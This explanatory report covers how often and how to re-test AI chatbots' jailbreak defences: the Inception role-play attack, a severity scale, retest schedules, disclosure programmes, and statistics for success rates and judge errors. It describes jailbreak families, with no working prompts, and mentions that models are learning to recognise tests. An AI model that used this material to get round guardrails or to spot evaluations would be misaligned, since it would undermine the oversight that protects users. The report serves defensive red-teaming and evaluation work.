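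Inception is a role-play attack that places one fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek among the affected services and notes that almost the same wording worked on several of them.

The only evidence that Inception works again is the researcher's own report of a single retry, which cannot show how often the attack succeeds. If he is right, either the original fix never worked properly or a later change undid it. Replaying his stored prompts after each update would have caught either problem. His case also suggests that Anthropic's 99% figure may not last, although a role-play attack and a request to fix code may depend on different guardrails.

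### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how severe a jailbreak has to be before a government or company should act. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after the model returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

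A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results to find its level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
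| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public or very easy to find |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the reviewer rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which the reviewer may raise, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it.

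Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. Finding the same flaw with a jailbroken model today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and the attacker would gain nothing.

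On this scale Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0, since all eight comparison models could write the same exploit. That score is reasonable for the outputs in the report, but Anthropic drafted the scale during the dispute, and the rule about capability gain supports Anthropic's side. The score also depends on whether the reviewer considers only what a jailbreak has produced so far or also what it could produce on harder targets.

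Using other models as the baseline creates another problem. If one company releases a powerful model with weak guardrails, the same outputs from a competitor's jailbroken model count for less because attackers can already get them elsewhere. This correctly describes the immediate risk, but if every company used this baseline to decide which jailbreaks to fix, each could cite the others' failures as a reason to do less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that leading AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

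Ratings can rise as well as fall. A role-play prompt that gets only textbook answers from a weak model may get expert help from its successor. Publishing a secret jailbreak also makes it more severe. If Pliny's withheld technique works as claimed, publishing it would raise its discoverability score to the maximum without any change to the model. A stored rating is therefore of little use without its date and the names of the baseline models.

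In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. The Forum's criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, and several of the same companies are involved, so the proposal is probably a later version of the CJS scale.

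## When organisations repeat the tests

Severity ratings and success rates go out of date, so an organisation that relies on them has to decide when to test again. It can test on a fixed schedule, such as every week or quarter. It can also test whenever someone changes the model, system prompt, filters or tools, or after an event such as a published jailbreak or an incident.

### What each kind of timing misses

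| Timing | What starts a test | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date | Weaknesses that attackers find and use between two dates |
| Change | A new model, prompt, filter or tool | New attacks on an unchanged system, and changes that nobody recorded |
| Event | A public jailbreak, a report or an incident | Secret jailbreaks, and weaknesses that nobody has noticed |

Testing on a fixed schedule limits how long a weakness can go unnoticed. If weaknesses appear at random times and every test catches them, quarterly testing finds them after about six weeks on average and three months at worst. Long intervals also make it harder to trace why results changed. If a team had tested Claude Fable 5 on 10 June 2026 and got different results on 10 September, it would have had at least two possible explanations, because Anthropic changed the model's classifiers twice in between.

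Testing whenever the system changes can catch a failure before it affects users, and the cause is usually clear. Rerunning old prompts before release would have shown that a public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But this approach requires somebody to recognise that the system has changed. An employee who adds documents to a chatbot's knowledge base may not think of this as altering the system, even though the documents become part of the model's input. The approach also misses failures that arise when attackers get better but the system stays the same.

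Event testing keeps up with attackers, but it always starts after someone has found the jailbreak. It doesn't start at all if the finder keeps quiet, as Pliny the Liberator says he has done with a universal jailbreak. A weaker point release, like the one AI4I measured in Fable 5.1, also doesn't trigger a retest until someone tests it and finds the weakness. Events at other companies matter too, because almost the same Inception prompts worked on several companies' chatbots.

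An organisation that already tests after changes and in response to events can leave more time between scheduled tests, because these only have to catch what the other tests missed.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines all three kinds of timing. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting.

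The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and signing a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list, so they would have to show compliance another way for any model these duties cover.

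The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter does not cover a company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

| When | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| At points it chooses and justifies, such as a date, a training stage or wider user access | Run lighter tests, which can be automatic |
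| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and report it to the EU's AI Office |
| When it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds | Repeat the full assessment and update the report |
| When a deliberate change to the model is the reason | Finish both before the changed model reaches the market |
| Every six months, for its most capable models | Update the report, with some exceptions |
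| Every 12 months after release, or sooner if its safety framework may be failing | Review the framework itself |

For a company that releases models often, the pre-release assessment matters more than the six-month limit. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so its newest model would rarely have reached that limit.

A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, even though attackers may have learned a lot in that time. A new universal jailbreak could still give the company good reason to think that its safety case had failed. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving a similar model, but not a published jailbreak or a loosened filter. Each company must also write down in advance the conditions under which its safety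 case would fail, and it could remove the doubt by including a universal jailbreak among them.

Companies do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". They can also skip the six-month update and outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, including in its guardrails, that would materially raise the risk. A company that has not rerun its jailbreaks may not know about such a difference. After AI4I's results for Fable 5.1, a company would be unwise to use either exception without rerunning its jailbreaks.

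Signatories of the Code commit to guardrails that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking. The more a company's safety case depends on a guardrail, the more thoroughly the company has to test it. The company also has to consider how likely the guardrail is to become less effective. The Code doesn't list attacks or set a maximum success rate for them, so two companies could follow it with very different test suites. Its glossary describes good practice, such as using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training.

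Signatories have to assign responsibility for this work and provide the staff, money, information and computing power it needs. One way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist because companies most needed clarification on who is responsible for what.

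### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties have applied to these companies since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information or access to a model, require better safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

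The office itself can check only a small part of the testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of the office's evaluation unit in July. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

Much therefore depends on the companies' own reports, which must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If 2% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, five random samples would contain a success only about 10% of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and it will probably need to when a result depends on rare failures.

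### What tools can do and what companies say they do

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent attacks an AI system using prepared prompts. Microsoft recommends that customers run it when they upgrade or fine-tune a model, before deployment, and on a schedule afterwards. The cloud version can start runs at set intervals (Microsoft, *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*). Customers can also build the tests into CI/CD pipelines, the automated steps that check and release each software change (Microsoft, 2025). Pipelines suit testing after each change because a failed test can stop the release.

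A large company may have dozens of AI agents and rely on each agent's owner to remember to test it. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends scheduling these tests centrally and watching for drift, meaning gradual changes in the results.

Garak, NVIDIA's scanner, is free and open source. A team chooses the model to test and the attacks to run, and can schedule the same command to run every night. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces the tool with an imagined team that has just launched an internal chatbot on an open-weight model when security staff ask whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. A first scan at that point is useful, but too late to catch a failure before launch.

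A tool's scheduling feature doesn't show that customers use it or act on the results. That evidence has to come from the organisations themselves, and their public statements are often vague about timing. OpenAI said it would keep attacking GPT-5.6 automatically throughout its deployment, and it reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. This is better evidence than a tool's list of features, but outsiders could more easily check a promise to run a particular suite every week and publish the number of failures.

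### Keeping the attack set current

A test suite that nobody updates will cover only old attacks. Organisations can find new ones through their own red teams, user reports, bounty programmes, research papers and social media. Someone has to collect them regularly, or event-triggered testing will depend on whether anyone happens to hear about a new attack.

The tester next reproduces each jailbreak on the organisation's own system. A screenshot is not enough, as the dispute over Pliny's first Fable 5 post showed. The tester tries the attack several times and records the exact messages, the settings, the date, the model that replied and the share of attempts that worked. A jailbreak that fails but has worked on a similar system still belongs in the suite, since a later change could make it work.

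The tester then writes variants with different wording, cover stories or languages, in case the guardrail has learned to block only the original prompt. But a role-play attack with ten versions counts ten times as much towards the total as an attack with one, so the tester should report each jailbreak family separately.

A jailbreak that has failed for a year is still worth testing because it could start working again. Running such tests less often is safer than dropping them. A team with an archive of 1,000 old attacks can cover all of them in 20 nights by running 50 a night. It can drop a test for good if the test duplicates another, targets a feature that no longer exists, or is meant to elicit something that is no longer harmful. When the set changes, the team should compare two rounds using only the tests they share.

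Organisations should keep some tests unseen by the people who repair the guardrails. Suppose known and unseen attacks from the same families both succeed 20% of the time before a repair. Afterwards, the known attacks succeed 2% of the time and the unseen ones 17%. The repair has mostly taught the system to recognise the known prompts. Once engineers have used an unseen test to guide a repair, it counts as known and needs replacing.

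Developers can also train on test material by accident. To help prevent this, testers can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data. Signatories to the EU Code have agreed not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. A business that tests a hosted model for its own purposes may not count as an outside evaluator, so putting the same rule in its contract would be safer.

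### Getting reports to every affected company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Google instead offers feedback buttons inside its product. Researchers can use these to mark a reply as unsafe, but they cannot explain how they produced it and get no confirmation that anyone has read the report.

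Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit such programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. They suspect that legal risk also discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a record of a known weakness could help someone sue for negligence.

The best existing programme for organisations to copy is Anthropic's, which takes reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Reporters can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

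They ask all developers to make four changes:

- limit confidentiality agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other companies
- publish the criteria for rating severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year, instead of during bounty programmes that last a month or two
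- share jailbreak data and defences with competitors regularly

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them consistently and tell all affected companies and relevant governments at the same time. Researchers would have to keep the details private while companies worked on a fix. They could then publish the details and collect a company-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

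CERT/CC has coordinated responses to ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends AI vulnerability reports into CERT/CC's process, though companies can choose whether to take part.

The proposed clearinghouse would help with repeated testing because a reported jailbreak could be added to every company's test suite at once. But its central store of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves, and a waiting period would do little to protect open-weight models people have already downloaded. The clearinghouse would also depend partly on money from the companies whose failures it publishes, so it would need strong protection for its independence.

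The EU Code already bars signatories from blocking publication by independent evaluators for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, yet their bounty programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks have confidentiality terms with no fixed end. The rule covers evaluators who test released models under the Code, so it may not help most bounty hunters, but the companies' signing suggests that they can accept a time limit.

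### When the provider changes the model

When a company rents a model through an API, the provider can change the system without the company doing anything, a problem that developers do not have. Fable 5's customers, for example, faced its withdrawal and two classifier changes within three months of launch, even if their own code and system prompts stayed the same.

Some providers let customers choose a fixed version of a model. This helps, but the filters around the model may still change, and providers eventually retire old versions. Customers also cannot count on official reports to warn them. Signatories to the EU Code send their full safety reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

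The customer therefore needs to run a small set of tests often, even when its own staff have changed nothing. The set should include harmless questions as well as known jailbreaks. If the jailbreaks start to work and the service also refuses fewer harmless questions, the provider has probably loosened a filter. If the service refuses more of both, the provider has probably tightened one. Saving the model name and stop reason with every reply makes the cause easier to find.

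Before testing, the customer should get the provider's written permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to obtain harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, so the provider could suspend the account that the product depends on. Customers can choose test requests that suit their product. A shop should test whether its chatbot helps with fraud or dangerous repairs, while the provider is better placed to test for help with biological weapons.

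The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025, addresses companies in this position more directly than the EU Code does. It covers organisations that operate AI systems as well as those that develop them. Under the code, both should make sure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Before using an outside component, which would include a hosted model, an organisation should assess the component's security risks.

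A business in the EU that builds on someone else's model can also report a suspected breach of the AI Act by the model's developer. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reporting may help with serious failures, but it is too slow to replace the business's own tests.

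### Limits of time and money

Testers also need enough time to complete each round. In 2026 some outside testers told Axios that developers now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That period includes designing the test and analysing the results, so rerunning a finished suite should take less time, but a few days is very short for finding new attacks.

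Testers also often share one API connection with a cap on requests. Suppose three teams split a cap of 60 requests a minute equally, so each can send 28,800 a day. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on all 360 of its harmful requests would take one team 540,000 conversations, or almost 19 days without a break. A team with three days would finish 16% of them. FAR.AI avoided most of this work by dropping weak attacks early, and a team with a tight cap would have to do the same or test fewer attacks.

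Fresh test material can also be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Jailbreak prompts are usually much cheaper, but tests of what a jailbroken model can do may need unpublished flaws like these.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says many of these limits exist because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He also warns that models are learning to recognise tests. A stored suite could be especially easy to recognise because it reuses the same prompts.

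Companies that test their own chatbots have fewer access problems but still have to pay. When Microsoft (2025) launched its AI Red Teaming Agent, it charged customers based on their use of the service that judges the replies. Under this kind of pricing, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles that part of the bill, which is a reason to run a small set of tests often and a large set less often.

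### A schedule for a company chatbot

The following schedule is invented. An electronics retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a hosted model. The chatbot can look up orders and answer questions about repairs. The retailer has its own input filter in front of the model. The model's provider has agreed to the tests.

| Tier | What runs | When | Owner | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
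| 1. Quick check | 40 known jailbreaks and 40 harmless questions, once each | Every night and after every edit | On-call engineer | Undo the edit, or run tier 2 if nobody made one |
| 2. Regression suite | 300 known jailbreaks, five times each, and 300 harmless questions | Every Monday, after an incident, and before a new model, prompt, filter or tool goes live | Product manager | Stop the release, or tighten the retailer's filter if the weakness is already live |
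| 3. New attacks | Unseen prompts and an adaptive attack program with a fixed budget | Every quarter and before a new model goes live | Security lead | Repair the weakness and add the attack and its variants to tier 2 |
| 4. Outside testers | Two people for a week | Every year and before the chatbot can issue refunds | Head of risk | Delay the launch or remove the tool |

The security lead also tries to reproduce each relevant, newly published jailbreak within a working day. If the jailbreak works, the team treats it as a tier 2 failure.

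Tiers 1 and 2 need about 10,200 conversations a month on the regular schedule. Assuming each conversation costs 2 cents, including the judge, that comes to about $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If the outside testers charge $1,000 a day each, their week costs $10,000, about four times as much as a year of the automated tests, so the retailer uses the testers rarely and saves everything they find.

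The retailer decides before each run which results will stop a release, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the results. A single successful jailbreak stops the release if the request could lead to serious injury. For less serious requests, the release stops only if the success rate rises by more than chance would explain.

Suppose three old role-play jailbreaks start working one Wednesday night. Nobody at the retailer has changed anything, so the engineer runs tier 2 early. Role-play attacks now succeed much more often than on Monday, success rates for the other attack families have not changed, and the chatbot refuses fewer harmless questions. The provider has probably loosened a filter. The product manager tightens the retailer's own filter, accepting some extra false refusals, and reports the problem to the provider.

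The security lead then writes new variants of the three attacks and runs them against the tighter filter. If they still work, the retailer replaces the chatbot with a contact form until it has a better fix. The security lead, not the product manager, decides when the chatbot can return, because the product manager is responsible for keeping it available and may be tempted to bring it back too soon. The retailer borrowed this separation of roles from the EU Code, although the Code does not apply to it.

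## Telling a weaker guardrail from a noisy measurement

The invented retailer stops a release if the attack success rate rises by more than chance would explain. To apply that rule, its team has to check that both rounds measured the same thing, then work out how large a difference chance alone could produce. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the tests are meant to measure the same quantity and do so accurately. Running more attacks reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't make the comparison valid if either condition fails.

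### What has to stay the same between rounds

Six parts of a test can change the result even if the guardrail is exactly as strong as before.

| Keep the same | How a change can mislead | If it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Milder or more harmful requests move the rate | Compare only the requests that both rounds share |
| Attacker and its settings | A better attacker makes the guardrail look weaker | Run the new attacker on the old system too |
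| Number of tries | More tries give each request more chances to succeed | Save every try in order and compare at the smaller number |
| Sampling settings | More random replies make rare failures easier to find | Run both systems with the new settings |
| Judge | A stricter or more lenient judge moves the rate | Have the new judge score the old round's saved replies |
| Access route | An API and a chat product may have different filters | Test both routes side by side |

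The test requests may be less harmful than they seem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of these prompts without any jailbreak. Some were ordinary questions, such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. If a team replaced prompts like these with clearly harmful ones, the measured jailbreak success rate would probably fall even if the guardrail stayed the same.

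Success rates can also differ between two rounds because the same attack was run with different settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the automated search PAIR with nine combinations of settings on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The best combination succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, but the average across combinations was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one combination succeeded. A team that recorded only the attack's name could see its measured success rate drop by almost 30 points because someone had changed the settings.

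The number of tries allowed per request can help reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time and a nested role-play attack 32%. But the rewording attack had up to 25 tries per request, while the role-play attack had one. When both had up to five, the role-play attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. For this second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

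Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, matters more when each request gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

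A model may comply with a plain request, without a jailbreak, if the request is sent enough times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 flawed prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, Llama 2 7B complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trying the plain requests as many times as the attack. The same applies to any measure that subtracts the plain-request rate, such as MLCommons' Resilience Gap.

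The access route can also change the result. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 through a bare API but equally well in claude.ai. Both rounds should use the same route and count empty replies and errors the same way.

### Running old and new side by side

When a team has to change part of the test, for example because its attacking model is out of date, it can run the old and new versions of the test together for one round. In an invented example, a company has replaced both its chatbot's model and its attacking model.

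| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3% | 6% |
| New model | 5% | 10% |

The fair comparison is between 6% and 10%, the new attacker's success rates against the old model and the new one. Comparing the company's last round with this one would show a rise from 3% to 10%, but part of that rise comes from the new attacker, which also does better against the old model. The company should report the 6% and 10% figures and start its new series of results from 10%.

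Runs of the two models should alternate over the same days. If the team tested one model on Monday and the other on Friday, a filter change on Wednesday would affect only the second model's results.

If the provider has already retired the old model, a team that kept the old attacker can still run it on the new model. In the example, this gives a fair comparison of 3% with 5%. A judge is easier to replace, because the new judge can score saved replies and the team doesn't have to repeat the attacks. If the team can do none of this, it should mark a break in the series and not compare results across it.

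### Could four successes become nine by chance?

Suppose the test did not change between rounds. Of its 200 attacks, 4 succeeded in the last round and 9 in this one, so the success rate rose from 2% to 4.5%.

The jailbreak success rate has more than doubled, but chance could easily explain the increase. If the guardrail had not changed, each of the 13 successes would have been equally likely to fall in either round. They would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 26% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 6.

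That doesn't show that the guardrail is as strong as before, because a test this small would usually miss a real rise of this size. The chance that a test detects a real change is called its power, and testers often aim for 80%. If they also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of attacks they need in each round is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

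*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates in the two rounds. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 2% and 4.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0626 / 0.000625, or about 785 attacks per round. With 200 attacks per round, the power is about 29%. A suite of that size can reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate is about 8% or more.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs its suite every night with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 79% chance of at least one in 30 nights. Checking ten jailbreak families separately in a single round, at the same 5% rate for each, gives about a 40% chance of at least one. The team can set a stricter threshold for an alarm in routine checks, or rerun the attacks after each alarm before it acts.

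### Comparing the same prompts

Using the same prompts in both rounds can make a test more sensitive, because the team can then look only at the prompts whose results changed. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results. The 4 old and 9 new successes could overlap in several ways:

| Old successes that still work | Old successes that now fail | Prompts that newly work | Chance of a split this uneven |
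|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 6% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 13% |
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 27% |

In the top row, five prompts changed, all in the attacker's favour. If the guardrail were the same, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so all five would go the same way 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, but it is much stronger evidence than the totals alone. If results always overlapped this much, 80% power would take a little over 300 prompts instead of 785. In the bottom row, pairing the prompts gains nothing.

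Teams can make this comparison only if they save the result for every prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues advise.

Because a model's replies vary, a prompt can also fail in one round and succeed in the next with no change to the system. Running the old version twice shows how often this happens. The team can then send every prompt whose result changed, in either direction, another 20 times to each version. Only these repeat tries should count, because the team chose the prompts based on their earlier results. If the five newly working prompts succeed in 30 of 100 repeat tries on the new version and 4 of 100 on the old one, the new version is clearly weaker against them.

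The retailer doesn't require a statistical test for the most dangerous replies. It stops a release after a single successful jailbreak on a request that could lead to serious injury.

### What zero successes can hide

The rule of three, which also gave the bound for FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches, implies that zero successes in 300 independent tries are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success, so a guardrail that blocked every try in the test could still be likely to fail against a patient attacker.

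Both calculations assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue of real attacks. Suppose one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but trying every request 100 times still succeeds on only 1% of them. An adaptive attacker may do better than the calculations suggest by using each refusal to improve the next prompt. A provider may also ban the attacker's account partway through.

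Near-copies of a prompt give less information than the same number of independent tries. Suppose the 300 tries consist of 30 prompts with ten slight variants each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The test then gives about as much information as 55 independent tries, so even with zero successes, the true success rate could be above 5%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict the effect of more tries when some requests are harder than others. They try each request a limited number of times and estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution. One version of their formula is:

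*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − *S*(*n*)] × (*n* / *N*)^α

*S*(*n*) is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the *n* tries made, and *S*(*N*) is the predicted share after *N* tries, a larger number. The estimated value α determines how quickly the share rises with more tries. It is low when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding.

In an invented example, 40% of requests succeed at least once in 100 tries, and α is 0.3. The formula predicts that 70% will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, the figure would be 99%.

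Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the results of 1,000. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points and their introduction gives 1.25, while a simpler method was off by 12.04 points. They also found two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini whose order reversed by the fifteenth try, so a ranking based on single tries can mislead. Their formula implies that every request will eventually succeed, so it could overstate the risk if a classifier blocks some requests every time.

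### Errors and drift in the judge

The judge can also create successes that never happened. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship:

measured rate = *h* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Here *h* is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies in a check against human labels. At that rate, it would count four or five of every 200 harmless replies as successful attacks, which is about as many successes as there were in the first round of the invented example. When successes are this rare, someone should read all of them, because reading 13 replies is quicker and more reliable than correcting the rate with a formula.

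These errors add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report at least one successful jailbreak on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every reply was harmless. Their calculation assumes that the errors are independent.

Their experiments show how much the choice of judge can matter. Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. On Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers checked had just translated the request back into English. The study used small models, ran the full experiment only once and did not validate the stricter judge, but these limitations are unlikely to account for a gap of 93 points.

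Language-model judges can also be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. With plain harmful requests, one judge correctly judged 45% of replies from a Llama model and 58% from a Gemma model. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

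These figures overstate the problem for an ordinary test, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The warning about agreement applies more to AI4I's panel, which also judged only flagged replies, though with much newer models as judges.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better judge. Their system divides a reply into short pieces, selects those that bear on the harmful request, and repeatedly improves the selection by checking whether it is relevant and concise. This removes the stories, disclaimers and other padding that jailbreaks tend to produce. The system then judges whether the selected text fully answers the request.

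JailMeter correctly judged whether a jailbreak had succeeded in 97.27% of 330 human-labelled replies from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 29% to 81% for eight other methods. Replies with obvious refusal phrases had been removed beforehand. Accuracy alone can mislead here, because only about 22% of the replies were successful jailbreaks. One method scored 77.88% without identifying any of them, while JailMeter identified 94.5%. JailMeter also had an advantage, because its designers wrote the definition of success that the labels followed, and some of the other methods used different definitions.

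Huang and colleagues then used a smaller, cheaper version of JailMeter to test 11 jailbreaks on four Llama and eight GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family. This supports the view that developers have become better at stopping published attacks, though AI4I's results for Fable 5.1 show that a single release can be worse at it. Smaller models sometimes resisted better only because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak. The researchers had checked their judge's accuracy only on GPT-4o-mini's replies, so its errors may differ on replies from the other models.

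Even an accurate judge can change between rounds if it is a hosted model that its provider updates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell a changed judge from a changed product. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed "anchor set" of replies, which the judge then rescores at regular intervals. Because the replies stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge and not the product.

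Li's method limits the false alarms that come from frequent checking by keeping a score that works like a gambler's fortune. Before the judge rescores each anchor, the program stakes part of this score on a bet that the judge has drifted. If the judge has not changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks.

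This method detected a real switch from one Gemini judge to another in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new result raised false alarms in 75% of runs where the judge had not changed. Li tested scores for general quality, not harmfulness, so a team testing jailbreaks would have to choose its own anchors. These should cover every jailbreak family and include replies that open with a refusal and then help anyway.

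### The Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 counts

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports 426 confirmed jailbreaks on Fable 5 (2.72%) and 1,282 on Fable 5.1 (8.19%), each from 15,652 attempts. The rates differ by about 21 standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a difference caused by chance. Testers usually treat a difference of more than two standard errors as too large to be due to chance.

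The attempts were not fully independent, because AI4I used every request in two attack families and many requests resembled each other. Even if the attempts were equivalent to only 626 independent ones per model, a twenty-fifth of the total, the difference would still be more than four standard errors.

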